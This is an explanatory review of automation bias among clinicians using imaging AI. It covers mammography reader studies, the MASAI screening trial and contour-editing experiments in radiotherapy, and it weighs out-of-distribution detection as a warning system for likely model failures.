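# Automation bias in clinical imaging AI and out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard

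## What are automation bias and out-of-distribution detection, and why are they linked?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even against contrary evidence. Out-of-distribution detection is a family of software methods for recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input outside the range it can handle. Both are relevant in hospitals where clinicians review the output of artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets medical scans. Some researchers have proposed that the software should warn clinicians when the model is likely to misread a scan, on the theory that a warning will restore the scrutiny lost to automation bias.

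### Imaging AI and the clinician's review

In diagnosis, imaging models assess a scan. A model may mark a possible tumour on a chest X-ray or propose a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. In segmentation, a model draws a contour, the outline of an organ or tumour on the scan. Radiotherapy depends on contours because radiation that kills a tumour also harms healthy tissue. The clinic has to know where the tumour ends and where the nearby organs lie before it plans the beams. An error in the contour changes the dose that some tissue receives.

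Drawing contours by hand is slow, and experts often draw the same organ differently. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) give the clinical reasons for automating the work in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Delays before radiotherapy correlate with lower survival, and inconsistent contours can make the treatment worse. Hand drawing is also poorly suited to adaptive radiotherapy, in which the clinic images the patient repeatedly and adjusts the plan as the anatomy changes.

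A clinician normally reviews the model's output. The radiologist decides what goes into the report, and a physician checks the contour and corrects it if needed before treatment begins. Automation bias matters because it weakens this review.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research. As flight computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection, psychologists began to ask how this affected pilots' vigilance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. They described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that pilots rely on the computer's signal instead of looking for themselves.

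Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, such as when a radiologist overlooks a small lung nodule that the software did not mark. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice. For example, a physician approves a liver contour that runs into the stomach, and the clinic plans the treatment around it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a simple flight simulation. Eighty undergraduates had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and press a button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events. It gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. When the prompt was missing, participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared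 with 0.18 for participants without it. When the instruction was wrong, participants followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the gauges contradicted it. Only one participant never followed a wrong instruction.

Participants produced these results even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. On average, they judged the aid to be less reliable than it was (about 81% against a true 94% for announcing events), yet they relied on it more than their own estimate warranted. The group with the aid still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, but did much worse on the few events where the aid failed. The participants were students doing a game-like task, so the specific error rates do not carry over to radiologists.

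Medical research shows a similar mixture. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, noted that most studies of clinical decision support find better performance overall, but that the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that the bias also occurs in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which checking the system's answer was complicated. Human-factors researchers had tied the bias to divided attention, which gave reason to doubt that findings from pilots, who juggle several tasks, would apply to a radiologist, who may have a single scan to interpret. Lyell and Coiera also warned that few studies had reported a statistical comparison with a control condition.

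The evidence from imaging has grown since then. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, calls automation bias the most thoroughly documented risk of human-AI interaction in imaging, based on experiments in mammography, chest radiography and pathology. Generative models may add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion*, another 2026 review, raises the concern that their fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

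### Why reliability can hide rare errors

A reviewer who checks 100 contours may find 20 that need correction if the model is poor, but only one if it is very good. It is hard to stay attentive when checking almost never turns up an error. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift.

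Some of this relaxation is reasonable. A more accurate system's output is more likely to be right, and clinicians have other work to do. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical decision support, applies the same logic to cases where a system raises no alert. The more sensitive a clinician believes the system to be, the more strongly the absence of an alert counts as evidence that the patient is well. This argument is theoretical. The inference is wrong when the system has missed something, and a clinician who trusts the system has less reason to check.

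A reviewer who relaxes as a model improves could cancel out the improvement. Suppose a model misreads 10 scans in 100 and an alert reviewer catches nine of the errors, so one reaches a patient. A better model misreads only two scans in 100, but its reviewer has relaxed and catches one of the two. One error still reaches a patient, although the model makes a fifth as many errors. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may relax much less than this, or more.

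### Out-of-distribution scans

A segmentation model learns from a training set of scans on which experts have already drawn the contours. Statisticians use "distribution" to mean the range of cases from which such a set comes. An in-distribution scan falls within the range a model can handle, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) scan falls outside it. Authors disagree about what puts a scan outside. Traditionally, an OOD scan is one that differs in kind from the training data. In a second sense, common in work on safety, it is one on which the model is likely to fail.

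The two senses of "out-of-distribution" can classify the same scan differently. A model may accurately contour a scan from a new make of scanner that looks unlike anything in its training set, yet poorly contour an ordinary-looking scan with a faint organ boundary. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Woodland, Patel and colleagues adopted the second sense because a warning meant to counter automation bias has to appear when the output is wrong. They used the same sense in 2024.

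Sorting scans in this way requires a measure of how bad a contour is, and the usual one is the Dice coefficient. It is twice the volume that two contours share, divided by the sum of their two volumes:

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (volume A + volume B)

Suppose a physician outlines a liver of 1,500 cubic centimetres, a model outlines 1,300, and the two outlines share 1,260. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 1,260 ÷ (1,500 + 1,300) = 0.90. The model missed 240 cubic centimetres of liver and included 40 that are not liver. The coefficient ranges from 0 for outlines that do not overlap to 1 for identical outlines. It does not show where the outlines differ, and Woodland and colleagues acknowledge that measures of the distance between the two surfaces may better reflect whether an outline is clinically acceptable.

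Their main cut-off was 0.95. A scan counted as in-distribution if the model's contour scored at least that much against the physician's, since such a contour would rarely need editing, and as OOD if it scored lower. If a model produced fewer than two contours that good, they lowered the cut-off to 0.80, which they still considered acceptable for clinical use. In the 2024 study, two models outlined the liver on the same 352 scans from one Houston hospital, each with an average Dice of 0.90, but 349 scans were OOD for the model held to 0.95 and only seven for the model held to 0.80. Whether a scan is OOD in this sense therefore depends on the model and the standard of quality as well as on the scan.

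### Failure detection and its measures

Nobody can compute a Dice coefficient for a new patient when the model is used, because that requires a physician's contour for comparison, and the model's purpose is to spare the physician from drawing one. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute when the model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Woodland and colleagues cited this as a problem with simply showing confidence values to clinicians. A wrong output with no sign that it is wrong is called a silent failure.

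Failure detection means trying to predict, at the time of use, whether the model's output for a particular scan is wrong, whatever the cause. OOD detection in the second sense is similar, but it assesses whether the scan itself is beyond what the model can handle. A detector gives each scan a number, the OOD score. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the software shows a warning, or flag.

Four measures describe how well a detector performs. Suppose a model handles 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and fails on the other 50. A detector flags 45 of the failures and 95 of the scans the model handled correctly.

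| Measure | Meaning for a failure detector | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of failed scans that the detector flags | 45 of 50, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of good scans that it leaves unflagged | 855 of 950, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of good scans that it flags anyway | 95 of 950, or 10% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random failed scan scores above a random good one | Requires the individual scores |

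Sensitivity and specificity are also used in diagnosis, where sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a reader identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader clears. Specificity and the false alarm rate add up to 100%. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms, so a false alarm rate means little without the corresponding sensitivity. Woodland and colleagues therefore reported the false alarm rate at a fixed sensitivity, 75% in the 2023 paper and 90% in the 2024 paper.

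The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. Suppose that two failed scans score 9 and 4, and three good scans score 5, 3 and 2. The failed scan scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failed scan and a good one, the exception being the 4 paired with the 5, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

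### The proposed safeguard

Challen and colleagues linked unfamiliar scans to unwary reviewers in 2019, before the work on liver contours. They described a usually reliable system that confidently predicts a low risk of cancer from an input unlike its training data, and a busy clinician who does not challenge the prediction. They proposed that the system make no prediction in such cases. Woodland and colleagues instead proposed a warning, which leaves the model's contour on the screen for the clinician to correct.

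Their argument, made in 2023 and 2024, has four steps. The first is that segmentation models fail on scans unlike those they were trained on. Medical training sets are narrow because labelling is expensive, some conditions are rare and privacy limits what hospitals can share. A model can therefore do well in tests at outside hospitals and still fail on something new after a clinic adopts it. Their example is a liver model from *Automated Contouring of Contrast and Noncontrast Computed Tomography Liver Images* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The model produced acceptable contours for 48 of 50 scans and failed on two that showed ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and a stent.

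Because the models do well on most scans, clinicians who review the contours may come to depend on the models and look less carefully. Woodland and colleagues wrote in 2024 that good performance "could exacerbate automation bias".

The third step is that software can recognise the scans on which a model will fail. The authors concentrated on "post hoc" methods, which work on a trained model, so that a hospital could add a detector to a system it already uses.

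In the last step, the clinician is warned that the model has probably failed if the OOD score passes the threshold, then re-examines the contour carefully and corrects it. Both papers state that this "would protect against automation bias", and so protect patients with unusual scans. For support, the 2023 paper cites the review by Goddard and colleagues, which it says found that clinicians over-rely less on a system when it displays low confidence beside recommendations that are probably wrong.

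The four steps are empirical claims that need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether models fail on unfamiliar scans, and whether a detector finds those scans, by running software on stored images. Woodland and colleagues did this with liver scans. Testing whether reviewers relax, and whether a warning makes them look again, requires experiments with clinicians. A patient benefits only if all four steps hold. If a detector flagged eight out of ten failures, and clinicians corrected half of the flagged contours, the warnings would lead to four corrections.

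## How often do clinicians follow a wrong AI diagnosis?

A warning about a likely AI error helps only if clinicians would otherwise have accepted the error. Researchers have tested this in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of scans under controlled conditions. Most of this work concerns mammography. Radiologists often do worse on scans where the AI is wrong, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time after correct advice and 20% after incorrect advice. In another, the AI's false alarms did not affect the most experienced readers' judgements overall. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the evidence does not yet establish how often clinicians follow incorrect AI advice in routine practice.

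### Computer-aided detection in the 2000s

Radiologists used software to look for tumours long before the current generation of AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked parts of a mammogram that might contain cancer and left the interpretation to the reader. One program, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it also averaged two marks per case. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers found or how many healthy women they cleared.

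In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how likely readers are to miss a cancer that the program has also missed. The trial included only about 16 such cancers, so they put together a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The program had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, placing no prompt at all on nine of those mammograms and prompts only in the wrong place on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the prompts and found 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% with prompts in the trial.

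To check whether the cancers were hard to see, the researchers gave the same mammograms, without prompts, to 19 other readers, who found 68% of the cancers. The gap between the two groups was widest for cancers on mammograms that had no prompt when the first group read them.

| Cancers in the test set | Found by readers with CAD | Found by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
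| Prompts only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No prompt (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six senior readers then re-examined the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Readers with CAD still found fewer of the remaining unprompted cancers than readers without it (33% versus 54%).

These are omission errors, and Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations for them. A reader who sees no prompts may stop searching too early. Or the reader may notice something odd but take the lack of a prompt as a sign that it is harmless, although the program's makers designed it to draw attention to abnormalities, not to judge them. This inference is understandable, because when a program prompts most healthy mammograms, one without prompts is probably normal.

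Some readers did not notice that the program had become much worse and was missing more cancers. Of the 10 who returned a questionnaire, five rated the prompts as more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting.

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. Lower qualifications in the CAD group are unlikely to explain the difference, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who read without CAD. The set also contained far more program errors than readers would see in a clinic.

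American hospitals adopted CAD on a large scale anyway. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit, and attributes this partly to how radiologists read alongside the software.

### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

Newer systems can offer a conclusion as well as a mark, such as a BI-RADS category for the whole mammogram. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when that conclusion is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next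 40, 12 were incorrect.

When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it for 80% to 82% of mammograms. For the 12 mammograms with an incorrect suggestion, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

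Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to commission errors in which they followed an AI suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The fall from 80% to 20% may reflect help from correct suggestions as well as harm from incorrect ones, because both figures come from radiologists who were receiving suggestions and the study does not compare them with unaided reading. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and incorrect ones took away 40. A BI-RADS category guides the next step in a patient's care and is not itself a diagnosis, so a wrong category is not the same as a missed cancer.

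A pilot study in mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a similar pattern. Radiologists had a 78% chance of diagnosing correctly after a correct AI suggestion and a 72% chance of diagnosing incorrectly after an incorrect one. Their error rate did not differ significantly with experience, so the partial protection that Dratsch and colleagues found in very experienced radiologists may not apply in every setting.

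Some of this effect may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

### Ten screening readers and a commercial AI

The most informative recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real product and recorded where readers looked. The 10 readers came from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then interpreted the same ones six weeks later with prompts from Lunit's software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

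The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 mammograms with cancer and placed false prompts on 14 of the 20 without.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, equivalent to finding 10 of the cancers unaided but only five or six with the AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, gives a p-value of 0.002 for the difference, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

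Surprisingly, median specificity on the 14 healthy mammograms with false AI prompts rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader cleared five or six of the 14 women with AI, up from three without it. AuntMinnie describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI had placed two prompts with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so when they could see the prompts.

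The eye tracker recorded fixations, moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it on cancers that the AI missed. On healthy mammograms with false prompts, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. Correct AI output did not change how readers looked at the images. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers instead, and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) misprints the fixation lengths as 54 and 56 seconds, which is longer than readers typically spent on a whole case.

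Taib and colleagues infer that readers overlooked the tumour because they searched less thoroughly when the AI failed to mark the right place. Readers did fixate less often, which supports this explanation, but the drop was small, equivalent to about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. The typical reader, meanwhile, missed four or five more cancers out of 14. An average over the whole image could hide a larger change at the tumour itself. Readers may also have looked at the tumour and taken the missing prompt as a sign that it was harmless, as Alberdi and colleagues had suggested two decades earlier.

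Taib and colleagues advise vendors to tune their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false prompts. They also advise against adding prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. These recommendations conflict for any given model, because lowering its threshold finds more cancers but also produces more prompts. A vendor could satisfy both only with a better model.

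### Why missed cancers did more harm than false prompts

Omission errors are the greater danger when the AI's output is a set of marks, perhaps because they are harder to catch. A reader can check a false prompt by looking at the place it marks, but can discover a missing prompt only by searching the whole image as if the AI were not there. A suggested BI-RADS category is harder to check than a mark, because verifying it takes much the same work as rating the mammogram from scratch. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes that such differences help to explain when AI assistance works, but no study it reviewed had tested the idea.

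Ease of checking does not explain why specificity went up. A simpler explanation is that readers with AI became less willing to recall women for further tests. That would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and Taib and colleagues found both changes.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a larger Swedish study, supports this interpretation. It used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the mammograms in pairs and discussed any that either had flagged. They did this first without AI and, at least six weeks later, with Lunit's software. An earlier study had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

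| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

When the radiologists used the AI, their results moved towards the AI's own on both measures. They missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women.

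After seeing the AI's output, readers switched from flagging a mammogram to clearing it 168 times, and from clearing to flagging six times. About a third of the 168 switches (57) were wrong because the woman had cancer. Nearly all of them involved findings that the reader had considered only mildly suspicious. Switches based on wrong AI output were more common for subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than for clearer ones, such as tiny calcium deposits.

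### False prompts and inexperienced readers

False prompts can still mislead, particularly inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Normal loops and branches can look like aneurysms. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without a commercial AI, which had placed false prompts on half of the scans.

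The three least experienced readers, all trainees, rated the falsely prompted arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from nine to 21. Among the three board-certified general radiologists, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be chance. The three specialist neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI.

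The same trainees benefited most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

Kim and colleagues selected scans for their true and false prompts rather than for aneurysms the AI had missed, so their study does not really measure omission errors. The readers' comments suggest that such errors could occur, since many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up a prompt for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A reader can therefore act on a false prompt without believing it, and a reader study that records only the final decision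 does not show whether the reader believed the prompt.

### The limits of reader studies

All of these experiments included far more AI errors than clinicians would normally see, and they isolated the effect of the AI in different ways.

| Study | Readers and scans | Scans with wrong AI output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 readers, 60 mammograms | 32 of 60 | Different readers with and without CAD |
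| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 readers, 50 mammograms | 12 of 50 | Correct and incorrect advice, no unaided reading |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3 readers, 758 mammograms | 133 of 758 | Same readers, always without AI first |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 readers, 20 brain scans | 10 of 20 | Same readers, half of the scans with AI in each session |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 readers, 60 mammograms | 28 of 60 | Same readers, always without AI first |

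Researchers include so many AI errors because missed cancers are rare in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and the AI misses only some of those cancers. A study with realistic proportions would need many thousands of mammograms to include 14 missed cancers, the number Taib and colleagues used.

The high share of cancers changes how people read. When the 758 women in the Swedish study were originally screened, radiologists found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Radiologists reading the same mammograms in the study, without AI, found 81% and cleared 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and began to flag more mammograms. The study readers also lacked the earlier mammograms and symptom reports available to the original radiologists, which may explain part of the change.

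This affects measurements of automation bias because the unaided reading is the baseline. The AI appeared to reduce sensitivity from 81% to 75%, but 75% is still higher than the 61% radiologists achieved in the clinic. Part of the loss measured in an experiment may come from the AI making unusually suspicious readers behave more as they normally do. The 71% baseline in the study by Taib and colleagues may be inflated in the same way.

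Other features of the experiments could make the bias look smaller than it is. Readers who see the AI fail repeatedly may learn to distrust it during the session, whereas in a clinic they might see it perform well for months. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist, wrote an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues. Hall reports her warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system could overlook a drop in its performance after a software update. The readers in the Taib study had little previous experience with AI, so they had had little time to come to trust it.

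In two of the studies, readers read every mammogram without AI first and then with it, so differences between the rounds could partly reflect practice or a habit of recalling fewer women in the second round. A group that read the set twice without AI would have shown how large these effects were. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers changed how they looked at the images only when the AI was wrong, which is hard to explain by practice alone. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by mixing aided and unaided scans in each session.

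Whether readers see the scan or the AI output first in each case may also matter. Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks first, which probably gave the marks more influence. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI output. That may help, but Alberdi and colleagues gave their readers similar instructions and still found a large difference on unprompted cancers.

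The small number of readers limits the precision of all these estimates, especially the comparisons by experience, since Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers who ran a 2026 experiment with six readers and a 30% AI error rate described their results as evidence of the direction of the bias, not of how often it occurs in screening. The other studies are also good evidence that wrong AI output can mislead qualified readers, but a figure such as 32 percentage points should not be applied to a hospital, or to physicians checking contours.

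### How AI can help overall and still mislead

Studies that analyze all scans together often find that AI improves performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms both with and without AI. Half of the mammograms had cancer. Accuracy improved with AI, and Hall (2025) reports that the readers' AUROC for telling cancers from healthy mammograms was 4% higher. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ detectably.

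Eye tracking showed that the radiologists spent more time looking at tumours and less at the rest of the breast. The researchers describe this as a more efficient search, which is true when the AI has marked the tumour. If the tumour is outside the marked area, the same habit draws attention away from it. The effect may also depend on the display. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer when the software's marks were on the screen.

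In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers acknowledged that over-reliance could cause missed cancers but considered the risk relatively low, because AI can match radiologists in accuracy. High accuracy makes wrong output rarer, but it is weak evidence of how radiologists respond to wrong output.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

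The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These are a useful check because they include cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the rate to a rise of almost a fifth. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

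MASAI tested AI on ordinary screening patients, with real consequences, so it is a much better guide to the overall effect than any reader study. Its radiologists could still have had automation bias. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. If the marks help radiologists find five more of every 100 marked cancers, they find 45 more. If their sensitivity on the missed cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study, they find 32 fewer. The screening programme finds 13 more cancers overall, but 32 women miss a diagnosis that an unaided radiologist would have made.

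The balance depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Let *m* be the share of cancers it misses, *g* the gain in sensitivity on those it marks and *l* the loss on those it misses:

Net change in sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *l*

If the AI raises clinicians' sensitivity by five points on the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses, overall sensitivity rises as long as the AI misses fewer than 5 ÷ 37 of the cancers, or about 14%. In the test set that Taib and colleagues used, it missed 35%, so the same gain and loss would reduce overall sensitivity by about eight points. The five-point gain is invented, but the calculation shows how a screening trial and a reader study can reach opposite results and both be correct. A trial's totals combine the cancers that the AI marked with those it missed, so a larger gain on the marked cancers can hide a loss on the missed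 ones.

*Augmentation or erosion* cautions that the difference in quality between the evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm may reflect what researchers chose to measure more than the true balance of effects. Researchers usually design large trials to detect benefits and seldom harms, so the evidence of harm comes mostly from small studies.

Radiologists also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI output, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. This happened in a British study by Google, the NHS and Imperial College London, which used about 115,000 mammograms from five screening centres. When the AI and a radiologist disagreed, other readers made the final decision, and they overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had correctly identified, according to the Croatian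 news site tportal's *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*. Telling radiologists to trust AI less could therefore prevent some missed cancers but cause others, unless they knew on which scans to doubt it.

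## Do clinicians overlook errors in automated contours?

Clinicians who edit an automated contour often leave part of its error in place. In the most direct experiment, about 70% of the error remained on average after physicians finished editing. Few studies have tested this, however, and the early warnings about automation bias in contouring relied on research into diagnosis. Woodland and colleagues call the bias the main concern with human review of contours, but cite no experiment on contours as evidence. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system, in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

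### From contour to dose

A model outlines the organs and sometimes the target, the region the radiation should treat. After a clinician reviews these contours, planners expand the target by several millimetres to allow for movement and uncertainty. Planning software then arranges the beams to give the expanded target the prescribed dose while limiting the dose to nearby organs.

The dose calculation treats the contours as correct. If the target contour leaves out part of a tumour, that part may receive too little radiation to kill it. If the target contour is too large, healthy tissue receives the treatment dose. An organ contour that is too small leaves some of the organ unprotected, and one that is too large can lead planners to reduce the dose to a neighbouring tumour. Clinics often use the same contours for the whole course of treatment, so the error recurs at every session.

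The dose figures for the finished plan do not reveal such an error, because the software computes them from the same contours. Court, Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026), using prostate plans in which they had deliberately entered too small a margin. The clinic's standard required 98% of the expanded prostate target to receive at least 57 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose). The plans passed when the dose was measured on the undersized target, where the median was 59.0 Gy, but failed on the correct target, where it was 56.2 Gy. The mistake was in the margin, but a target contour that is too small can have the same effect.

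Many contour errors have little effect on dose. Baroudi and colleagues report that 78% of the studies they reviewed found little or no difference in dose between plans based on automated and manual contours. The effect depends on where the error is. An error of a few millimetres can matter where the dose falls steeply between a tumour and an organ, while a larger error far from the beams may have no effect.

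### What a high Dice coefficient can hide

The Dice coefficient measures overlap across a whole organ, so a small error in a large organ barely lowers it. Suppose a model outlines a liver of 1,500 cubic centimetres correctly but leaves out a piece of 15 cubic centimetres, about 3 cm across. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 1,485 ÷ (1,485 + 1,500) = 0.995. It would be the same if the piece lay beside a tumour or at the far end of the liver, or if the missing tissue were a thin layer over the surface. This contour would count as a success under the 0.95 cut-off that Woodland and colleagues used.

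In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software*, a 2026 study, reviewers rated one lung contour a failure despite its good scores. The patient had atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung). The reviewers also accepted some contours of the oesophagus and bladder that had scored poorly, because a clinician could easily correct them.

### Experiments with known errors

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a contouring error physicians remove in adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer, which uses a new plan at each session. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so software has to transfer the target contour from one scan to the next. The researchers selected 13 small sections of the target boundary that two algorithms had placed more than 5 mm apart.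 Nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed where each section belonged.

Thirteen physicians at a German hospital edited both algorithms' contours in separate sessions, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. The contour that started out worse also ended up worse in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). If the physicians had fully corrected the errors, this would be expected at most half the time. On average, 70% of the error remained after editing, so a boundary that began 10 mm out of place would end up about 7 mm out. The most effective physician left 43% of the error and the least effective left all of it. Physicians with at least two years' contouring experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than those with less experience.

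The physicians made the larger change to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they had not simply missed the errors. They moved the boundary but stopped too soon. This resembles anchoring bias, in which a first interpretation influences a later judgement too much. Such partial correction also differs from the outcomes in most of the diagnostic reader studies, which recorded whether a reader found or missed a cancer. A consensus contour built from all 13 physicians' edits still contained about 62% of the error, which suggests that a second reviewer who starts from the same contour may add little protection.

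An unclear boundary cannot fully explain this result, because the same physicians drew different final contours for the same patient depending on the contour they started with. The study was limited to one hospital and to places the researchers chose where the algorithms disagreed strongly. AI had outlined the bladder and rectum, but the target contours came from image registration, in which software aligns an earlier scan with a new one and carries the contour across. The experiment therefore tested how physicians edit automated contours in general, not contours drawn directly by a neural network.

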